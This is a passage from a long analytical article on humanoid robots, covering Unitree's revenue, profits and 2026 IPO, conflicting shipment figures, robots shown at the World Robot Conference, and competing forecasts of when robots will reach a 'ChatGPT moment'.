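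The loop might also mostly produce robots that are good at tasks they have practised. Ten minutes of practice per task would help factories, but Wang's test rules out practice in the customer's home. To pass it, the loop would have to produce skills that work in new rooms from the start, including the last few centimetres of each movement.

The results would therefore depend heavily on where Unitree put its test robots. Ten thousand robots in one hall could learn thousands of tasks and still fail in a dark kitchen. Spreading them across many homes and workplaces would expose the agents to more of the variation that causes failures, but resets, repairs and supervision would cost much more. To check whether the extra expense was worthwhile, Unitree could keep a few hundred homes out of the loop and test each new version there. If the success rate rose at the practice sites but not in those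 homes, the loop would be producing better-trained robots without bringing the ChatGPT moment much closer.

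## Are humanoid robots products yet, or still exhibits?

Humanoids are already products in the sense that companies sell thousands of them at a profit. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from them in 2025, more than from its robot dogs. But most buyers use humanoids for research, teaching or entertainment, or to collect training data for other robots. Few yet depend on one for work they would otherwise pay a person to do, which is the use Wang had in mind in August.

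### Who buys Unitree's humanoids

Before listing, Unitree published three years of accounts in its draft prospectus of May 2026. The table shows its revenue by product type, in millions of yuan.

| Product | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 3.0 | 107.3 | 867.8 |
| Four-legged robots | 119.4 | 230.5 | 697.6 |
| Components | 26.9 | 44.5 | 103.7 |
| Other | 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and took in an average of about 158,000 yuan for each. That is well above the G1's starting price of 99,000 yuan, probably because some buyers chose larger models or paid extra for versions they could program.

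Unitree lists the main uses of its humanoids as research, software development, education, performances and services. Its typical customers are universities, research institutes and technology companies. Jiemian reported, based on earlier disclosures, that the company had sold its humanoids only into non-industrial markets.

For a university laboratory, a G1 is a finished product. The researchers need a robot that walks, survives falls and runs their code. Poor generalisation puts off factories, but laboratories may be buying the robot to work on that problem, for example by finding out how to make it tidy an unfamiliar room.

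Entertainment is a real market too. Xiong Youjun, chief executive of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, argued in Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) that the emotional appeal of singing and dancing robots is a legitimate source of demand. A shopping centre that hires a dancing robot for a weekend gets the show it paid for, but it may not hire one again once the novelty wears off. Unitree told investors that weaker demand for robot rentals could push manufacturers into a price war.

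Unitree also disclosed that it had not yet widely used its general models for robot tasks in its products. It was testing them in places such as its own factory, where one model could assemble joint motors. Buyers in 2025 therefore got a capable body and a good low-level controller, but had to supply much of the software for useful work themselves.

### Why the shipment figures disagree

IDC counted more than 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. More than 85% went to performances, education, research and exhibitions, according to an article on the World Internet Conference's website. That leaves about 2,700 at most for everything else, including factories, warehouses and shops.

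Morgan Stanley put humanoid robot shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier, with Chinese companies supplying 97%. China Securities Journal reports that the bank took the figure from a market research firm, which the newspaper doesn't name. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) gives the same total and credits "industry data", so the two reports probably share a source.

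About 65% of those robots are in entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Morgan Stanley's figures. The other 35% would be about 6,700 robots in six months, compared with at most 2,700 in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because IDC's categories include exhibitions, for example, while Morgan Stanley's include data collection. Even so, the number of humanoids with other uses has probably risen a good deal.

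China's industry ministry says Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn't Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026). That is more than twice China's share of Morgan Stanley's total, which is about 18,500.

Part of the gap arises because the ministry counts output while Morgan Stanley counts shipments. A robot in a warehouse, or one that its maker keeps for testing, appears only in the ministry's total. Unitree, one of the largest makers, increased its stock of parts and finished goods by about 650 million yuan between the end of 2025 and September 2026. If a humanoid costs about 63,000 yuan to make, which assumes the company's average profit margin in 2025, that increase would cover the cost of about 10,000 humanoids. The actual number is probably lower, because the stock must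 also include parts and robot dogs.

Unsold robots are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The ministry may also use a broader definition, perhaps including wheeled robots with humanlike arms or small educational models. Yicai Global does not give the ministry's definition. Until the ministry publishes one, 40,000 is best read as a measure of production and 19,100 as the better guide to how many robots have reached customers.

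Different definitions also let two companies claim first place for 2025. Unitree leaves out wheeled robots and counts more than 5,500 humanoids. Its rival UBTech counts only "full-size" humanoids, which must be taller than 160 cm and neither toys nor remote-controlled. UBTech sold 1,079 of these for 820 million yuan, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Unitree's G1, at 127 cm, is too short to qualify.

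UBTech earned about 760,000 yuan per humanoid, nearly five times as much as Unitree, so it took in almost as much money from a fifth as many robots. Humanoid Guide's *Ubtech and Unitree Financials Highlight China's Humanoid Shift* gives a gross margin of 54.6% for UBTech's humanoids and says they work in car plants, logistics, electronics and semiconductor factories. This is the best evidence that industrial customers already pay high prices for humanoids.

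But Humanoid Guide also lists industrial data collection among the uses, and a factory may buy a robot to record training data without expecting it to replace a worker. China had more than 70 training grounds for embodied AI by June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026). These sites need robots, so the effort to make humanoids useful is a large source of orders. Other customers will eventually replace that demand if the training works, but otherwise the orders could dry up.

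Liu Yang, co-founder of the humanoid maker Infiforce, said that many commercial orders in 2025 were "display purchases for public relations" or partnerships to collect data. He said factory customers now want to know whether a robot can run for three or six months, cut costs and earn a repeat order, and that no company had fully passed that stage. Liu sells humanoids himself, so he had little reason to understate the industry's progress.

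### Work on the conference floor

The 2026 World Robot Conference had fewer dances and backflips than the previous year's, and more robots doing jobs. Zheng Xiaodan, who runs the robot business at the online retailer JD.com, told China Securities Journal that everyone was now interested in where robots could be used.

The clearest published speed came from X Square Robot's stand, where two robot arms sorted parcels of random sizes, shapes and weights without human control. Their peak speed was 1,816 parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds. That is fast enough to interest warehouse operators, but the newspaper gives neither an error rate nor a figure for human workers. At that speed, even a 1% error rate would leave someone to find and correct about 18 parcels an hour.

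At another stand, a barista gave instructions to an arm that made coffee, and a wheeled robot with five-fingered hands brought the cup to the table. Galaxea let visitors order a bottle of water by scanning a code, and its wheeled robot found the bottle in a model warehouse and packed it in just over a minute. The task is close to the errand Wang used in 2025 to describe a ChatGPT moment, but the robot worked in a place its makers had laid out.

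UBTech had about ten humanoids lifting and stacking boxes and sorting goods along a line. Jiao Jichao, a UBTech vice-president, told Global Times that they ran continuously, not just for timed shows. Continuous running is a harder test than a five-minute routine because heat, wear and small errors have time to build up. The demonstration would have been much more informative with a count of how many boxes the robots moved, how many they dropped and how many staff had to rescue over the five days.

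None of these reports describes a failed attempt, though robots running all day in front of crowds probably had some. The people showing the robots were more candid about their limits. Zheng said that robots were still not fast or accurate enough for JD.com's more than 3,600 warehouses, and that the company was improving them as it tested them.

The most useful machines at the show often looked the least human. X Square Robot's parcel sorters had grippers and no legs, and Galaxea's robot moved on wheels. Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that a humanlike upper body on wheels is steadier and cheaper and runs longer on flat floors. Legs help on stairs and rough ground, which most warehouses and shops don't have.

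### Jobs outside the exhibition hall

Galbot says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies across more than ten Chinese cities. Galaxea's warehouse system is in use in Beijing and elsewhere. Luo Tianqi, Galaxea's chief financial officer, told Xinhua that the system makes economic sense at night, when there are few orders but someone still has to be there to fill them.

That job suits a slow robot. At just over a minute per order, it could fill about 50 an hour. That might be far too few on a busy afternoon but plenty at three in the morning. The goods are in known places, mistakes usually cost little, and the robot replaces a whole shift even if it spends most of the night waiting.

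Factories are further behind. Xu Xiaolan, who chairs the Chinese Institute of Electronics, said nearly ten large carmakers, including BYD and SAIC, are testing robots on production lines for jobs such as moving materials and loading parts. Jiao said Huawei and Foxconn had begun buying UBTech's robots for their lines in 2026, and an unmanned sorting system was running at customers' sites in South Korea and Australia. Neither Xu nor Jiao gave speeds, error rates or a comparison with human workers. Google DeepMind's 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz lines is more specific, but it comes from a proof of concept.

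Robots from AiMOGA, a company backed by the carmaker Chery, are on traffic duty in 31 Chinese cities. They direct traffic in time with the signals, warn riders without helmets and answer questions at vehicle pounds. Global Times describes them as being at work, and they are probably useful to the police, but they hardly need to handle objects. A camera and a loudspeaker on a pole could do much of the same work, though drivers might pay less attention to them.

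Jeff Burnstein, president of the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told Global Times that it wasn't yet clear whether the humanoids sold in China were doing meaningful work. He still thought they were worth deploying, because they would learn from being used. But a robot that learns on the job is worth the customer's money only if it also does enough work in the meantime, or if the maker cuts the price in return for the data.

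### What Unitree earns

Unlike most robot companies, Unitree makes money. In 2025 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 60%. Revenue has kept growing since, but profit before one-off items has fallen. The figures in the table are in millions of yuan.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Profit before one-off items | Change in that profit on a year earlier |
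|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,699 | 278 | 591 | Up more than sevenfold |
| January to June 2026 | 1,152 | 274 | 244 | Down 19% |
| July to September 2026 | 665 | 113 | 105 | Down 17% |
| January to September 2026 | 1,817 | 387 | 349 | Down 19% |

The 387 million yuan that Yicai Global reports as third-quarter net profit is the total for the first nine months. Beijing Daily reports 113 million for the third quarter, and The Standard (2026) reports the other 274 million as profit for the first half.

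The 271% rise in profit reported in headlines is measured against a very low 2025 figure. Unitree's net profit that year was reduced by a non-cash charge of 349 million yuan for shares set aside for employees. Without such items, profit for the nine months fell by 19%.

Most of the fall in profit came from higher spending. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*, reports that third-quarter research costs were three and a half times those of a year earlier, mainly because of AI models, computing power and new staff. Over the first nine months of the year, sales costs tripled to 230 million yuan, including promotion through the Spring Festival Gala. Wang defended such spending at a business conference in Beijing on 26 November, saying Unitree would invest more in a promising technology even if profits fell.

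The products have also become less profitable. The cost of making them grew 78% over the nine months while revenue grew 56%, which cut the gross margin from about 60% to 54%. Unitree had told investors to expect more competition and lower prices. Its margin is still high for a manufacturer, but the decline suggests that selling robots to laboratories and entertainers won't stay as lucrative as it was in 2025.

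Foreign sales are another weak point. Unitree earned about 44% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission moved to bar new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots from the American market on national security grounds. Investors knew about this three weeks before Unitree's shares began trading.

### The listing

The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's IPO application on 20 March 2026 and approved it 73 days later, on 1 June. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) calls that time a record. Unitree sold 10% of its enlarged share capital at 150.80 yuan a share and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, or $900 million. It had planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan and spend nearly half of that on AI models for robots.

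The table shows what happened to the share price. The last column divides the company's total value by its 2025 profit before one-off items.

| Time | Share price (yuan) | Company's value (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 150.80 | 61 | 103 |
| Opening, 19 August | 1,100 | 445 | 753 |
| Close, 19 August | 845 | 342 | 579 |
| Close, 20 August | 687 | 278 | 470 |
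| Close, 28 October | 695.90 | 281.5 | 477 |

Unitree's shares closed their first day of trading 460% above the offer price. Early reports the next day had them down 11%, but they had lost about 19% by the close. The $66 billion valuation in Fortune's report matches the first day's opening price, and by that day's close the company was worth about $50 billion.

Large first-day gains are common in China. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that regulators tend to keep offer prices low to protect investors, so many buyers expect a new share to be worth more than it costs. Unitree's small offering added to the effect. The company sold only one share in ten and existing shareholders sold none, which left a limited number of shares for everyone who wanted to own the first humanoid maker on the mainland market. The STAR Market also has no daily limit on price changes in a share's first five trading days.

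The gain went to investors who had received shares in the offering. If Unitree had sold the same number of shares at the first day's closing price, it would have raised about 34 billion yuan, over five times as much. The 460% rise therefore shows that the offer price was far below what some investors would pay, not that the company's value had grown fivefold overnight.

### What the price assumed

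At the first day's close, investors valued Unitree at 342 billion yuan, the price of a much larger business than its accounts show. If Unitree eventually trades at 30 times its yearly profit, which would still be generous for a manufacturer, it would have to make about 11.4 billion yuan a year to be worth that much. That is 19 times its 2025 profit excluding one-off items.

If Unitree kept its 2025 profit margin and average humanoid price, and sold nothing else, it would need to sell about 208,000 humanoids a year, nearly 40 times as many as it shipped in 2025. At the lower profit margin of the first nine months of 2026, it would need to sell about 375,000. The research firm GGII, which Unitree cites in its prospectus, expects worldwide sales of about 606,000 in 2030.

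Laboratories and dance shows are unlikely to buy that many humanoids. The price made sense only if the robots were put to work on a large scale, or if investors thought that likely enough to pay for in advance. Some investors may have just hoped to resell at a higher price.

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Wang's forecast seemed to conflict with this enthusiasm, and on timing it did. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay 2.7 times as much for a business that will take off in three years as for the same business taking off in ten. Wang's range included both dates, and a price of 579 times the previous year's profit was hard to justify if the wait was ten years.

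Wang didn't contradict anything that Unitree had told investors. Three months earlier, the company had written in its prospectus that models for robot tasks were still at the research stage everywhere, that large-scale use of humanoids might come later than expected, and that people and ordinary automation were still better value in many factories. Wang was more upbeat in his answers to investors earlier in August, quoted by China Securities Journal, which focused on labour shortages and a growing market. Both views can be right, since a market can grow quickly for years without reaching the size that the share price implied.

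The fall on 20 August is weak evidence that the speech alarmed investors. Shares often fall back after a first day of trading like Unitree's, and the price had already dropped well below its opening level on the first afternoon, before Wang spoke. He had also given the same earliest date in April and July.

In October JPMorgan raised its rating on Unitree from underweight to overweight and its target price from 300 yuan to 995. 张 reports that the bank cited Wang's shorter timetable. JPMorgan now expects Unitree to sell 111,600 humanoids in 2028, up from its earlier forecast of 41,600, and to make an adjusted profit of 3.2 billion yuan. A price of 995 yuan would value the company at about 126 times that forecast profit.

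The shares rose by more than 65% in the seven trading days to 28 October, closing at 695.90 yuan, according to 千龙网's *宇树上市后首份财报！净利润增长271%* (2026). That was close to their price on the day of the August speech, although Wang's latest date had moved from ten years away to about five.

### Shops first, homes last

In October Wang expected humanoid robots to reach commercial services first, then factories, and homes last, Securities Times reported. Based on robot makers' plans, Unitree had predicted in its prospectus in May that manufacturing and warehousing would come first. Li Zhiying, an equities manager at UBS, also expects industry to lead, because factory tasks are repetitive, labour costs are clear and improvements are easy to measure.

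The evidence so far gives Wang some support. Galbot's pharmacies and Galaxea's night warehouses have fairly fixed layouts, and a robot there can take a minute over each order without causing problems. A car production line is more orderly still, and its tasks may be the simplest, but a robot that falls behind can hold up everyone after it. The distinction between industrial and commercial settings isn't clear, however, since some forecasts count warehouses as industry and others as commercial services.

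Homes come last on almost everyone's list because they are varied, full of soft and fragile objects, and home to children and pets.

### A robot that does one job well

In November Wang said companies need not wait for AI to mature fully before putting robots to use. His emphasis had changed since August, when he gave poor generalisation as a main reason for not promoting Unitree's working robots more widely.

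A factory or warehouse can decide whether to buy a robot with a simple calculation. The number of years it takes to recover the cost is

P / (s × W − M)

where P is the robot's price, W is the yearly cost of the workers doing the job, s is the robot's speed as a share of theirs, and M is the yearly cost of running it. Suppose the robot covers two shifts that cost 80,000 yuan each, and maintenance and supervision cost 40,000. At UBTech's average price of 760,000 yuan, a robot as fast as a person would pay for itself in 6.3 years, but one working at half speed would take 19. At Unitree's average price of 158,000 yuan, the half-speed robot would take four years, though a robot at that price might not come with the hands and software for the job.

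A robot that generalises poorly has to be retrained whenever its job changes, which adds to its cost. If retraining cost 50,000 yuan and the factory changed its products four times a year, the extra 200,000 yuan a year would wipe out the savings, even if the robot worked as fast as a person.

Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Global Times that more customers were now willing to work out their return on investment. His company started with logistics, partly because sorting centres have clear targets for speed and accuracy. A robot can meet those targets without being able to do other kinds of work.

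Unitree's history shows that a robot with limited abilities can sell well. The company sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, though none could pass the 80 percent test. Some inspect power stations or help firefighters, which requires walking over rough ground and carrying sensors but little handling of objects. However, most went to researchers, schools and consumers, according to Jiemian, so even this older business has only partly moved from selling interesting machines to selling ones that do practical work.

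### A million robots in a year

Wang thinks demand could reach about a million robots in the first year after a breakthrough, according to Yicai. That would be ten times the roughly 100,000 humanoids that China is expected to make in 2026.

Demand for a million robots would be plausible if they could do most household tasks, since that is about one for every 500 homes in China. At the G1's starting price, they would cost 99 billion yuan, about a third of the revenue of China's robotics sector in 2025. But a household would probably want to see a neighbour's robot work for a few months before buying one, and might not buy if that robot failed one request in five.

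Makers would also struggle to deliver that many robots so quickly. Wang said in November that even after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) arrives, robots would take a long time to spread because industry would have to expand production. His figure of one million is therefore best understood as a forecast of orders, and far fewer robots could be in use after a year.

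At the same event he predicted that China would make more robots than cars within five to ten years. The growth this would require depends on what counts as a robot. Yicai Global cites official 2025 figures of 34.78 million cars and 19.35 million robots "in a broad sense", so robot output growing 6% to 12% a year would overtake the 2025 car figure in that time. If he meant humanoids, output would have to grow by about 80% a year for ten years, or more than triple every year for five.

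## Do other forecasters agree?

Several people in the industry expect the breakthrough at about the early end of Wang Xingxing's range. Wang He of Galbot expects it in 2028, and Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese image-recognition company SenseTime, expects it at the end of 2027. In August neither gave a later date in case progress is slow, whereas Wang Xingxing said it could take up to ten years.

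Forecasters agree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different events. The table lists the forecasts in chronological order. The rows up to August 2026 predate GPT-6.

| Who and when | Event | Date | Reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, January 2026 | Humanoids match human ability | 2026 | Rapid progress in movement | Sells chips and software to robot makers |
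| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2026 | "Extremely, extremely good" robots | 2029 | AI that reasons | As above |
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics, March 2026 | ChatGPT moment | About March 2028 | A hundredfold increase in data | Raising money for a start-up |
| Wang He, Galbot, July and August 2026 | ChatGPT moment, by his own test | 2028 | More data and computing power | Sells robots and develops their models |
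| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics, August 2026 | ChatGPT moment, then broad commercial use | End of 2027, then 2031 or 2032 | World models and more data | Wants to list the company early |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2026 | First deliveries of the Optimus humanoid to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Hands, durability and AI should be ready by then | Needs growth outside cars |
| Deepu Talla, Nvidia, November 2026 | General-purpose humanoids with skilled hands | None given | Needs considerable further research | Sells chips and software to robot makers |

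### Galbot's two-part test

Wang He, Galbot's founder, spoke at the same forum as Wang Xingxing on 20 August, and 吴 and colleagues report Wang He's two-part test in full. First, a robot must succeed 70% to 80% of the time, zero-shot, at tasks that people can do without special training. Second, post-training must be simple enough for someone with no technical skills to adapt the model to their own setting and get a high success rate. The Next Web reported only the first part.

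Neither founder's test is stricter in every case. A robot that completed 75% of requests in every home would pass the first part of Wang He's test but fail the double 80%. One that was useless in one home out of five could still meet the double 80% while failing the first part of Wang He's test.

The bigger difference is that Wang Xingxing rules out special preparation, while Wang He makes it half of his test. If a robot dropped one plate in four when emptying the dishwasher, its owner could spend an evening correcting it. This would make an 80% robot much more useful, because the owner could improve it at the chores that matter most to them. Zhou and colleagues' real robot improved after a single demonstration, which is encouraging, though researchers rather than owners gave the demonstrations. Wang He also put no number on "high" and no time limit on "simple".

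He expects to get there by scaling, which means adding more data and computing power until the model's abilities jump. China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) reports that he based his date, the end of 2028, on how fast data is accumulating and how models are converging. That month a Galbot robot had made breakfast at a conference in Shanghai while spectators moved the bread, shifted the kettle and covered the cups with their hands. The robot found everything again and finished making breakfast. This is good evidence that it can cope with interference, but because Galbot chose the task, it is little evidence of how the robot would handle tasks it has never trained for.

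Wang He has a financial interest in this reasoning as well as in the date. If scaling is what robots need, investors should pay for more data and computers, and Galbot is one of the companies they would fund to buy them.

### Is more data enough?

Wang Xiaogang relies even more heavily on data. He chairs ACE Robotics, founded in July 2025, and told the Boao Forum on 25 March that the ChatGPT moment for humanoids was two years away. According to GMT8 Press' *Shangtang Technology Co-founder Wang Xiaogang* (2026), he said the industry had about 100,000 hours of data and that his company aimed to reach 10 million by the end of 2027.

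Five months later he moved the date forward by about three months, to the end of 2027. In the Reuters interview published in Gulf Times as *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), he still put the industry's total at roughly 100,000 hours of data, which he called "far from enough". He expected ACE to collect tens of millions of hours within two years by fitting lightweight sensors to people on production lines.

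A hundredfold increase could be plenty or far too little. In language models, prediction error has tended to fall as a power of the amount of data. If robots' failures did the same, then

failure rate = c × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data, c is a constant and α measures how quickly more data helps. Suppose a robot trained on 100,000 hours fails half the time. With 10 million hours, it would fail about 20% of the time if α were 0.2, which is roughly what Wang Xingxing's test requires. If α were 0.1, it would still fail about 32% of the time, and reaching 20% would take around 950 million hours. Reports of the two founders' August remarks include no estimate of α, so outsiders can check how much data they collect but not whether it should be enough.

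An hour of data can also mean very different things, depending on whether it comes from people or robots. On 25 August the American humanoid maker Figure announced Index, a platform where people upload videos of themselves doing everyday tasks. *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Index receives 30 minutes of new video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate Figure would collect 100,000 hours in under three days and 10 million in less than eight months. Video of people is therefore no longer scarce, and if it were as useful as robot data, Figure alone could reach Wang Xiaogang's target by the spring of 2027.

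Figure seems willing to bet on it. The company has paid contributors $15 million and plans to spend over $1 billion on data and computing within a year. According to WIC (2026), Shao Hao, who heads the phone maker Vivo's robot lab, argued at Boao in March that developers should use existing video of people instead of paying for expensive custom recordings. Rodney Brooks expects this approach to fail for skilled hand movements because video doesn't capture touch.

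Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, takes a position between these. In 机器之心's account of a podcast interview, he says the hard problem has moved from controlling robots' bodies to teaching them to make decisions, and that the field has to find what is worth scaling. He suggests that a model may learn better from other sources if it first gains a basic understanding of the physical world from a lot of real robot data. If so, a company with 10 million hours of video and few robots would get less from that video than rivals with large robot fleets would.

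ACE's plan could help settle the question. If the company has its 10 million hours by the end of 2027 and its robots still fail in unfamiliar shops, either the amount of data was not the main obstacle or the data was the wrong kind.

### Do general-purpose models change the date?

Wang Xingxing shortened his fastest estimate to one or two years because of GPT-6. Since its release, three other companies have discussed what robots still need, and none of them cited the model as a reason for a shorter timeline.

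Deepu Talla, Nvidia's vice-president for robotics, offers the clearest contrast. On 9 November he told reporters in Seoul that robots' brains were not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers, and that this needed much more research and innovation. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he drew a comparison with the 100 metres, in which a sprinter has to beat a qualifying time of about ten seconds before competing for a medal. In his view, self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots have now qualified, meaning they are good enough for some real uses, but general-purpose humanoids have not.

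His chief executive, Jensen Huang, had sounded much more confident in January. When asked how long humanoids would take to match human ability, Huang answered "This year", according to TechSpot (2026). In the same session he said that hands were extremely hard to build and that robots needed a sense of touch. He expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine finger work last. In March he told Nvidia's developer conference that robots would be "extremely, extremely good" in three years, according to eWeek's *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026*.

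With less than a month of 2026 left, the January forecast has almost certainly failed. Liang (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* that Nvidia's own demonstration in Berlin on 21 October exposed limits in the robot's control of its movements, its understanding of instructions and its stability.

Nvidia earns money from robotics whether or not the breakthrough comes soon. *Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game in Robots, Cars & More* (Parekh, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of about $10 billion a year in Nvidia sales for robots, cars and drones, around 3% of its revenue. Talla also recommended testing robots in simulated factories, for which Nvidia provides the software. But he had little to gain by contradicting his company's most famous slogan about robots, so his caution is more informative than Huang's optimism.

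On 21 October Musk said Tesla would deliver its Optimus humanoid to other companies around the end of 2027, for factory jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the robot's hands, durability and AI all need work first. The date looks close to Wang Xingxing's October forecast, but it is for deliveries, which Tesla could make with a robot that does one job in one factory. Musk's own aim is broader. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports him saying that a great deal of AI work remained to make Optimus useful at open-ended tasks, and that he expected Tesla to solve the outstanding problems around the end of 2027.

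Tesla's cars collect driving data on the road, but it has no such fleet of robots. It therefore intends to set up an "Optimus Academy", where between 10,000 and 20,000 of them would practise tasks. The robots will start with data from people and then learn by trial and error, in simulation and in the real world. Wang Xingxing described a test fleet of about the same size in November, so he and Tesla agree on the value of practice, though Wang puts more faith in OpenAI's next model.

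The schedule leaves Tesla little room for delay. In October Musk said the factory would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that he expects large-scale production in the same quarter as the first outside deliveries. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, advises against expecting large-scale sales in 2027. Musk had good reason to give investors an early date, because Tesla's quarterly profit had fallen 43% as its car business stalled, but the date he gave was still later than they had hoped.

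Physical Intelligence has given no date, but its products show that it thinks robots still need preparation. In October it began offering its newest models to other companies, which upload their own data, train the model further on it (fine-tuning) and run the result on their robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the work of adapting to a new task or place, but Wang Xingxing's test allows no such work.

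All three have investments to protect. A general-purpose model could undercut robot-brain companies such as Physical Intelligence. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for the company. Tesla and Nvidia have also invested heavily in their own robot training. Wang has the opposite incentive because Unitree sells robot bodies. Each side's view of GPT-6 therefore matches its commercial interests quite closely, and measured success rates are a better guide than either side's statements.

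### How reliable does a household robot have to be?

Talla listed five things that robots need before companies can sell them by the million: accuracy across varied tasks, reliability over many repetitions, safety, a reasonable cost, and people who feel comfortable around them. Wang Xingxing's test covers accuracy and part of reliability.

Musk also raised the issue of durability, saying Tesla had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use. He said its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough to last, since they can't heal as skin does. A household that made 20 requests a day would get about 600 out of a robot that lasted a month. That robot could pass the 80 percent test in its first week and still wear out too soon to be worth buying.

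Researchers outside the companies tend to raise the same concerns. An October article in MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, reported that humanoids were still far from general-purpose and that researchers blamed shortages of data and reliability. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a fictional 2036 in which general-purpose humanoids work in care homes, making beds and bringing residents water for their pills. The year is a setting for the story rather than a forecast, but Rachman, Lemon and Brady argue that the story will stay fictional unless robots become safe enough.

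This probably explains much of the gap between the short and long forecasts. Someone who expects 80% success in 2028 and someone who expects trustworthy care robots in 2036 may agree about how fast robots are improving. Suppose a robot succeeded 80% of the time in 2028 and its failure rate then halved every year. It would reach 99% a little over four years later and 99.9% between seven and eight years later, around the start of 2036.

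### One moment or a slow spread?

Wang He's forecast is consistent with a single sudden moment. He expects robots to be deployed much faster and on a much larger scale once they reach the threshold, eventually creating a market worth ten trillion yuan.

Wang Xiaogang told Reuters that even if the moment comes in late 2027, broad commercial use across industries will probably take another four to five years. That means 2031 or 2032, not far from Wang Xingxing's February estimate for large-scale use. ACE plans to have its models in at least 1,000 shops by August 2027, before the date Wang Xiaogang gives for the breakthrough, and in 10,000 a year later. He evidently thinks some shops can use robots that would fail a general test.

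Gao Jiyang of Galaxea described a gradual change in what robot companies sell. At first they mostly sell robots, with gross margins of 40% to 60%. Then customers subscribe to a complete solution for one kind of work, and margins fall to around 20%. Companies charge mainly for the AI's output only once robots can do many tasks in many places, and they may then sell the machines at a loss. By this account Unitree, with a gross margin of 54%, is still in the first stage. Gao also said that more than 100 open robot models had appeared in 18 months, with a marked improvement almost every three months, which sounds more like gradual progress than a single breakthrough.

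Costs also make a gradual spread more likely. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, in *Physical AI: The Economics of Putting Robots to Work* (2026), cites Anthropic research which found that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of working time in the United States. Better AI, cheaper motors and longer-lasting hands would each raise that share, making robots worthwhile for some jobs before others. Fortune also doubted that faster progress in AI would be enough, since robot makers still have to combine AI with hardware, sensors and safety systems at a price customers will pay.

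The strongest reason to expect a slow spread is that tasks require very different levels of reliability. A robot reliable enough to pick up toys may be far too unreliable to fetch medicine, so robots would become useful for one job after another, perhaps years apart.

Robots' abilities can still improve suddenly, as they did on RoboDojo between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and a software update can bring a better model to every compatible robot within days. So Wang Xingxing may be right about a sudden breakthrough in the laboratory, even if customers notice only a series of small improvements.

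In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) argues that many researchers saw GPT-3 as the key advance in 2020, two years before the public saw ChatGPT, and that capable coding agents arrived only in 2025. He places robotics' "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. On the same timetable, robots would have had their ChatGPT moment around the end of 2025 and would match today's agents in 2028.

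The first of those dates has passed without a robot that meets Wang's test, so either robots are developing more slowly or Lee's starting point is too early. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places them a stage further back, citing their trouble untangling cables and chopping vegetables. If informed observers can't agree whether robots have reached the equivalent of GPT-3, the comparison is of little use for predicting a year.

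### Is 80% a consensus or a slogan?

The timing partly supports The Next Web's doubts about the two founders' similar percentages. Wang Xingxing had publicly used the 80% figure since November 2025, eight months before Wang He gave China Daily his 70% to 80%. Chinese media had repeated it many times by then, so Wang He had almost certainly heard it, though he may have reached his own figure independently.

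Neither of them explained why the threshold should be at that level or why it should be the same for every kind of task. The number is probably a conventional round figure for "most of the time". The two tests look more independent of each other than the shared number does, because Wang He's test includes training by ordinary users, which Wang Xingxing's test excludes.

The agreement on dates deserves similar caution. These forecasters appear at the same conferences, face the same shortage of data and often want money from the same kinds of investor, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If r is the correlation between their errors, n forecasters are worth only

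n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2, so the other four would add very little to the first.

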